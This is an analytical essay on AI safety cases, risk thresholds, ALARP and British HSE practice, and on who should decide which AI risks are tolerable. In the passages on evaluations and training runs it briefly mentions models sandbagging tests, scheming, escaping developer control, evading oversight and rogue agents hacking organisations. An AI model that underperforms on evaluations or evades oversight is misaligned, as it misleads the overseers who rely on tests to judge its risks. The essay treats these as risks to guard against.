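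3. For familiar attacks, it describes specific "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with some technical skill but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. It replaces each risk model with tasks that it can safely set in a test. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The model fails the test if it raises the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.
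5. It shows that the exercises and the pass mark are realistic, using expert opinion or experiments that measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model.
6. It chooses how to run the tests. Volunteers can work with the model, or the model can attempt the exercises as an automated agent.
7. It reports the results and has somebody independent check them.
8. It argues that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Evaluators might have used poor prompts or too few tools, or the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

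Suppose apprentices solve 12 of 40 exercises, non-experts solve 4, and non-experts with the model's help solve 7. The developer can claim that the model doesn't raise non-experts to the level of apprentices. If the assisted group solved 11, the claim would still hold on these results, but a slightly better prompt might overturn it. AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as the results approach the threshold.

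Goemans and colleagues list many defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model is bad at. A foreign intelligence service might have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the model. The company might also hesitate to withdraw a profitable product, and it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

Step 3 of the template has another weak point. It requires developers to test only the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a system unable to do these is unlikely to manage anything harder. This assumes that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for models as for people. A model could fail an exercise that most apprentices solve and still be very good at something few people can do, such as searching millions of lines of code for one obscure flaw. The developer would need to support the assumption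 with separate evidence or test harder tasks as well.

The template also treats every claim as either true or false. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. Goemans and colleagues recommend research into assigning probabilities to claims and carrying them through the argument, so that decision-makers could see how confident to be in the whole case.

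The template is less useful to frontier companies now than it was in 2024. After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is unable to help attackers, so it would have to argue that its safeguards work. AISI had said that more capable models would need arguments about safeguards, and eventually about whether a model was trying to defeat them. The template also described it as very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag. OpenAI and Apollo Research have since measured scheming, so developers now need stronger evidence on that point.

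### How safe is "safe enough"?

A safety case can be rigorous without specifying how much risk counts as safe. The British tests define this with an upper limit and a duty to keep reducing risk even below that limit, but the AI documents rarely include both.

| Document | What counts as safe enough | Duty to keep reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's programme | No level given | None |
| Buhl and colleagues, example | Under a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an event killing at least 1,000 | None |
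| Goemans and colleagues | "No unacceptable cyber risk", at a level that others set | None |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | No level for AI, but a reference to HSE's 2001 document | None |
| AISI's February 2025 post | How to specify the top claim is an open problem | None |
| Habli and colleagues | "Tolerable residual risk", fairly distributed | A "proportionate" approach |
| Feakins and colleagues | A level that regulators, users and developers decide | ALARP |

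Buhl and colleagues give the only figure, purely as an illustration. It is a thousand times stricter than the loosest industrial limit in the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited, and a thousand times laxer than the strictest.

It would be very hard to prove that a model met this limit. In the example, experts choose dangerous abilities as "red lines" and evaluators test whether the model has them. A model could pass every test without anyone knowing whether the risk was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000. A month later, Goemans and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the earlier paper, stated their limit in words because they thought linking test results to a number would suggest more rigour than the methods could deliver.

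Bloomfield and Rushby explain how other industries deal with very small probabilities. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that an aircraft system will fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. They rely instead on knowing how the system works and on showing that its design rules out particular failures. AI developers don't understand their models well enough to do this, so they depend on tests and attempted attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give "very low confidence".

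Goemans and colleagues leave it to others to set the acceptable level of risk because it depends on AI's benefits as well as its risks. AISI likewise points to ministers' promise in Seoul to develop thresholds together. It is reasonable to leave an upper limit to governments, since they can choose one without knowing the details of each model. This works less well for ALARP, which depends on which safeguards a developer could still add and what they would cost. The developer has that information, so its safety case has to include the ALARP argument.

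The cyber template has no natural place for such an argument, because an inability claim excludes safeguards by design. A developer could add a second branch under the top claim, stating that no other reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk. The evidence would be a list of options, such as checking customers' identities or monitoring for suspicious requests, with the cost and expected effect of each. The developer might then have to adopt one of these measures if it was cheap enough, even for a model that passed every capability test.

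*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) shows that engineers can apply the principle to AI in a narrower setting, where a company wants to use a complex model, such as a neural network, in safety-critical work. The company estimates the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, counts the benefits of using the model, and compares it with the alternatives. This is easier than assessing a frontier model because the company knows what the model is for and what it would replace. The paper's definition of ALARP also differs from the courts' test, because it allows risk reduction to stop when it becomes "disproportionate" rather than "grossly disproportionate".

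### What assurance specialists object to

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name and notation of safety cases but little of the practice. In aerospace or defence, engineers begin the case with the first design and maintain it until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of the decisions engineers make along the way, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. AI safety cases, by contrast, are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because evaluators found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want them to also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data.

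This is a fair description of the cyber template, which contains no claim about how the developer built the model. Goemans and colleagues chose deployment as a starting point and expected later cases to address whether a company should start or continue training. AISI also said a full case would include the company's safety culture and the competence of its staff. Feakins and colleagues reply that later AISI work mentions development without much detail. They also object to a separate case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at each stage affect the others.

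Separate cases may be more practical because a company makes these decisions months apart, but somebody then has to check that the cases are consistent. A deeper problem is that developers know less than aircraft engineers about how design choices affect behaviour. Habli and colleagues, who are also at York and share an author with the Feakins paper, admit that designing for safety may be one of the hardest objectives to achieve with frontier models. A longer safety case can record what a developer did during training, but it can't show whether those steps worked if the developer doesn't know.

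Feakins and colleagues make a more technical criticism of step 2 of the template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack directly with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. This gap matters because monitoring shows that the company would probably notice a new attack, not that none will happen. The missing argument would have to establish that the company could notice and stop an attack before it did unacceptable harm, and the template's own defeaters cast doubt on that.

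Habli and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have concentrated too much on the model, because they consider safety a property of a whole system in its setting. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes no harm until somebody with hostile intentions and the necessary materials uses the explanation. Their approach, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), connects the safety case for a model to one for the system that contains it, and both to an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. They would reject a system that left one group with all the risk and none of the benefit, even if the total risk were low.

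Their example of an AI system for treating sepsis shows why the setting matters. The system recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. Clinicians made such changes in 3 per cent of cases, while the system recommended them in 35 per cent. After identifying this hazard, the researchers changed and retrained the model, and its figure fell to 8 per cent. A general test for dangerous abilities would not have revealed the problem, because it arises only when somebody uses the model to treat patients.

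Frontier developers can answer that they don't know all the settings in which people will use their models, and that some abilities are dangerous in any setting. Habli and colleagues largely accept this, and agree that developers should make sure that a model doesn't hide its behaviour or undermine human oversight, wherever it is used. The two approaches can therefore be combined. The developer would cover the abilities that are dangerous in any setting, and the hospital or airline that uses the model would cover its own hazards. The hospital would still need much more information about the model than developers usually publish.

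Bloomfield and Rushby also think that the Seoul commitments cover too few risks. They warn that small risks may become "intolerable" when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale. If a chatbot gave seriously harmful advice in one conversation in a million and held a billion conversations a day, it would give such advice 1,000 times a day. No single case would reach a threshold for catastrophic harm. HSE's concern with societal risk is mainly about single large accidents, so it doesn't fully address this problem either.

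Their main technical remedy is to put protection outside the model. Nuclear plants have independent systems that monitor a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and shut the reactor down if any leaves its safe range. Engineers can prove much more about a simple "guard" like this than about the reactor core or a language model. But a guard works only if it has something simple to check. It could stop an AI system from opening a valve too far, but no equally simple measurement distinguishes a student's question about viruses from a terrorist's.

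Specialists disagree about how to prevent another Nimrod. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases. But they also say that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "counter-cases", which argue the opposite of the developer's claim. This seems a sensible precaution when the company that writes the safety case also profits from the release.

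Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about what companies would do in practice, because a developer that has already decided to release a model can look for arguments for releasing it, and a well-drawn diagram may make those arguments look stronger than they are.

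### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This proposal would require a safety case during development, as Feakins and colleagues want, and would also cover dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training.

AISI's inability template would need changes for this purpose, because evaluators can't test a model that the developer hasn't finished training. The developer would have to test partly trained versions and predict what further training would add. It could limit how far ahead it must predict by following the example of Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools, and for additional training using about 10 per cent of the original computing power. Beyond either allowance, the developer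 has to prepare a new case.

If a company applied the 10 per cent rule throughout a training run that increased computing power tenfold, it would need about two dozen safety cases. Writing each one from scratch would delay the run or encourage the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software that updates an existing case with new test results, although some of the tools are still immature. Such software could quickly show which claims the latest results no longer support, but somebody would still have to decide whether to stop the run.

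## Who decides what is tolerable

Under the Seoul commitments, the company that trains a model also decides whether the model's risks are tolerable. It writes the thresholds, chooses the "trusted actors" who advise on them, tests the model and judges whether it has crossed one. The company does not have to follow the advice, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that the company must report what part outsiders played.

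In Britain, several bodies share the decision about what risk is tolerable. The Sizewell B inquiry called for published guidelines, HSE proposed the limits and invited comments, and ministers judged the risk at Canvey Island. A company makes the first assessment of its own plant, but an inspector or a court can reject it.

An AI company could consult the public as HSE did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether companies have done this, and one company scored 0 per cent for how it decided how much risk to tolerate. The assessors found no evidence that it had asked the public or a regulator what level of risk was acceptable, or compared its approach with the norms of other industries.

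### Equity, utility and technology when a company sets the limit

HSE's framework combines an equity rule, a utility rule and a technology rule. When a company sets the limit for other people, some of these rules still apply more fully than others.

Letting AI companies set their own limits weakens the equity rule most. HSE says this rule starts from the premise that everyone has an "unconditional" right to a certain level of protection. An AI company could adopt HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, but it could also relax the limit later if it explained the change. The people at risk would then have no right to that level of protection, because they could not hold the company to it.

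An equity rule also depends on who bears the risk. Suppose two models are each expected to cause ten deaths a year. The first spreads the risk evenly over 100 million people, so each has a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed. The second endangers only the 20,000 customers of a poorly protected waterworks, so each has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The two models are equivalent under a threshold for total deaths, but HSE's limit for individuals rules out the second.

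Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds draw most strongly on utility, because they concern outcomes and general welfare, while HSE regards a maximum level of risk as a matter of equity. These views are compatible because HSE's main limits protect each individual, while AI companies' thresholds mostly concern the total harm to society. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator can build fairness into a threshold, as American rules do by setting stricter limits for oil and gas facilities that put people in schools, hospitals or prisons at risk.

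The utility rule works only if the company counts other people's losses as fully as its own. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and prevents £5 million of expected harm, for which the company would have to pay £500,000 in compensation. The safeguard is worth having, but a company that looked only at its own accounts would reject it. Outsiders can't tell which calculation the company made unless it publishes the figures.

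The technology rule holds up best because developers know the latest safeguards better than anyone else and promised in Seoul to follow current best practice. However, no independent party decides what counts as best practice.

HSE does not require everyone who bears a risk to share the benefit, though it warns that people are more averse to a hazard when some groups, or future generations, bear more of the risk than others. Its limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", so somebody has to judge what that interest is. Ministers made that judgement for Canvey Island, whereas an AI company has to judge the social value of a product it wants to sell.

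Koessler and colleagues mention the affected people's consent as another way to make a risk acceptable. A company can ask its customers for consent, but it can't ask everyone a terrorist might attack with its model's help. Many of those people live in countries with no frontier developer and no regulator that has power over one.

### Should regulators set the thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, made an older version of this argument. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and he saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts also decide how much risk people should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use his work to criticise the AI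 industry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

A regulator can have the authority to set a limit without knowing enough to set a good one. Governments know less than developers about what models can do, and even developers can't estimate the risks reliably. AISI gave a similar warning about safeguards in a November 2026 letter to the British Prime Minister, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

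This is a good reason for regulators to rely on companies' information, but not for letting companies choose the limit. Under HSE's approach, the regulator sets the limit and each company shows that it has met it. This would suit AI once somebody can measure the risks well enough.

Governments also have their own interests. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) describes winning the AI race against China as a top priority for President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A government with that priority might choose a laxer limit than a careful company would. Voters can at least remove their government, but people outside the country have no more say over it than over the company.

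Ziosi and colleagues say that developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public should work out how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms. They do not include regulators. Standards bodies are well placed to decide how to measure a risk, but they have a weaker claim to decide how many deaths society should tolerate, because they are unelected.

### Competition

Companies that set their own limits may relax them to keep up with rivals. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Khlaaf and Myers West fear a "race to the bottom" in which developers and officials use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards.

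Public limits can change too, but HSE's have changed much less than Anthropic's. HSE's upper limits on risk to individual workers and members of the public are the same as in 1992, and ministers told the panel reviewing nuclear regulation not to change them. Anthropic's policy went from its first version to version 3.4 in less than three years. Some of those revisions were sensible, since AI changes faster than chemical engineering, but the company makes some changes to improve its method and others to concede to competition, and outsiders have difficulty telling which are which.

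Companies can answer that they also want outside rules. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* reports a letter of 15 October 2026 in which Anthropic proposed letting Californian officials ask a court to block a model if tests found a serious risk to society. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for laws on testing, auditing and the pace of development. A company that fears falling behind less careful rivals has a good reason to support such laws, but by supporting them it also in effect admits that voluntary thresholds are not enough.

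### Borrowed words and unearned authority

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changing what the terms require. Their paper is mainly about military and national security uses of AI in the United States, though much of the argument concerns company safety frameworks in general.

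They describe a traditional order of work in which society first sets a threshold for how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use, and engineers then use a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead referred to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Under this approach, the developer produces both the target and the argument for meeting it, so nobody independent has decided whether the target is strict enough.

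They contrast the frameworks' undefined terms, such as "large-scale catastrophe", with Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. At level 4, the highest, the system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. At level 1, it may fail up to once in 10. A valve that fails to stop 1 gas leak in 20 would reach only level 1. No company framework gives a comparable figure for how often its safeguards may fail before the remaining risk becomes intolerable.

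Somebody responsible for a hospital or a weapons system might see the familiar term "safety case" and approve a product with only "a veneer of safety". The word "intolerable" could mislead people in the same way. A British engineer might assume that a public body had set the limit and could enforce it, when in fact the company had set it and nobody had the power to enforce it.

The impression would be just as misleading if the Seoul drafters took the word from international standards. Khlaaf and Myers West take their definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from a 1999 standard.

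Defenders of borrowing terms from traditional safety engineering can point out that specialists in that field, including Bloomfield, Rushby and the York researchers, have helped adapt safety cases to AI. The terms also give critics a standard to apply. Once a company calls a risk intolerable, people can ask how large the risk is, who agreed to the limit and what happens if the company exceeds it. It would be harder to press those questions if the company had only promised to be responsible.

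Parts of the paper are less convincing. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that fear of "existential" risks has helped to lower safety standards. That may be true of people who want to build powerful AI before China does, but others who fear these risks want development to slow down or stop. The paper also treats many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025. By November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, rogue AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

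Their complaint about vocabulary does not depend on either point, and it applies to the Seoul text. "Intolerable" suggests that society has judged the risk, and the companies have not shown that it has.

### How much say did the British public have?

HSE's limits were largely expert judgements. HSE consulted on a draft of its 2001 document, which drew over 150 responses and about 10,000 website hits in a country of nearly 60 million people. Those who had never heard of the consultation could not object to the draft.

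Khlaaf and Myers West say that technologists should measure risks and leave it to democratic institutions to decide what is tolerable. Yet they quote Starr, an engineer who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, recommending an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year. HSE later chose the same figure for the public. Starr was only making a recommendation, but experts who propose the number, choose the comparisons and explain the result strongly influence the decision.

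HSE can reply that public opinion sometimes changed what it did. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers asked for a consultation on whether to license companies that run adventure activities for the young. The consultation paper acknowledged that the past risk of death was low and that governments normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE's numbers alone would not have led to licensing, but the public wanted it, and the new rules took effect in April 1996.

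HSE also accepts that a risk can be tolerable even if some people refuse to accept it, so no individual has a veto. The British procedure's advantage over the Seoul procedure is that a public body, which does not profit from the risk, has to give reasons to elected ministers who can overrule it. AI companies could copy the consultation fairly easily, but they can't create that accountability by themselves.

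### What happened to the ministers' plan?

Ministers agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. According to the UK government, they planned to prepare proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the Paris summit in February 2025. The two dangerous abilities they named were helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China took part in the talks but did not sign. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said at the time that the ministers' statement lacked detail.

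Governments did not deliver the thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* mentions a consultation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a January 2025 report that urged the Paris summit to add concrete thresholds to the companies' promises. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and universally accepted set.

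Even if the plan had succeeded, companies might still have decided which risks were tolerable. The ministers promised only to identify where risks become severe, although the Berkeley researchers read their statement as a sign that governments wanted to challenge the industry's self-imposed limits. Shared thresholds would have stopped a company from calling a severe risk minor, but it could still have called the risk tolerable.

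On 9 November 2026 the French government announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit counted six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, among its supporters. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

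Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting and is pursuing his own agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will adopt in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but none of the aims sets a maximum level of risk. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These could give governments a common way to measure risks, which they would need before agreeing on a limit.

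For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models. The British government still relies on requests to address the most dangerous risks from frontier AI, whereas HSE can take a factory owner to court.

### Have new laws moved the decision?

The laws of 2025 and 2026 give outsiders more power to check companies but mostly let the companies keep setting the limits.

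California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks and makes large developers report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state office will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first penalty is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois has a similar law, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

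Such laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own threshold. An auditor can find that a company broke its framework, but a company with a very lax framework could still pass.

The European Union goes somewhat further. Its Code of Practice requires measurable levels of risk, though the companies still define them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For a separate category of "high-risk" systems, the AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that does not specify who makes the judgement.

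| Measure | Who sets the limit | Who can check or intervene | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | Nobody with legal power | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | No public limit | Nobody with legal power | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code | Each company, in measurable levels | European Commission | In force |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Each company | State authorities | In force |
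| New York, RAISE Act | Each company | New state office | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Each company | Independent auditors | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| US Senate draft | Not settled | Federal government could block a model | Not advanced |
| California's new proposals | State, through minimum standards | Licensed verifiers and state officials | Need legislation |

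UA.News reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their cyber capabilities, and that the Commerce Department later rescinded the order. The order temporarily took a decision away from the company, but it was about national security and who could use the models, and did not establish how much risk the public should tolerate.

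Congress has considered a more general power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a decision in federal court. Congress did not take the draft further after the November elections.

California's government published the most ambitious proposals on 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would set mandatory standards, and licensed organisations would test models against them and report their full findings to regulators. Officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would stay in force during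 court review unless the developer obtained an injunction.

Anthropic's proposal would make officials go to court before they could block a model, so the developer would benefit from any delay. California's proposal would give that advantage to the public, which is closer to the British rule that an employer must prove it did enough. But a mistaken shutdown could disrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on the model, so California's proposal would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

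Emergency powers would still leave companies to decide how much risk to accept before an emergency. The mandatory standards could change that, but only if they set a maximum level of risk as well as the tests a developer must run.
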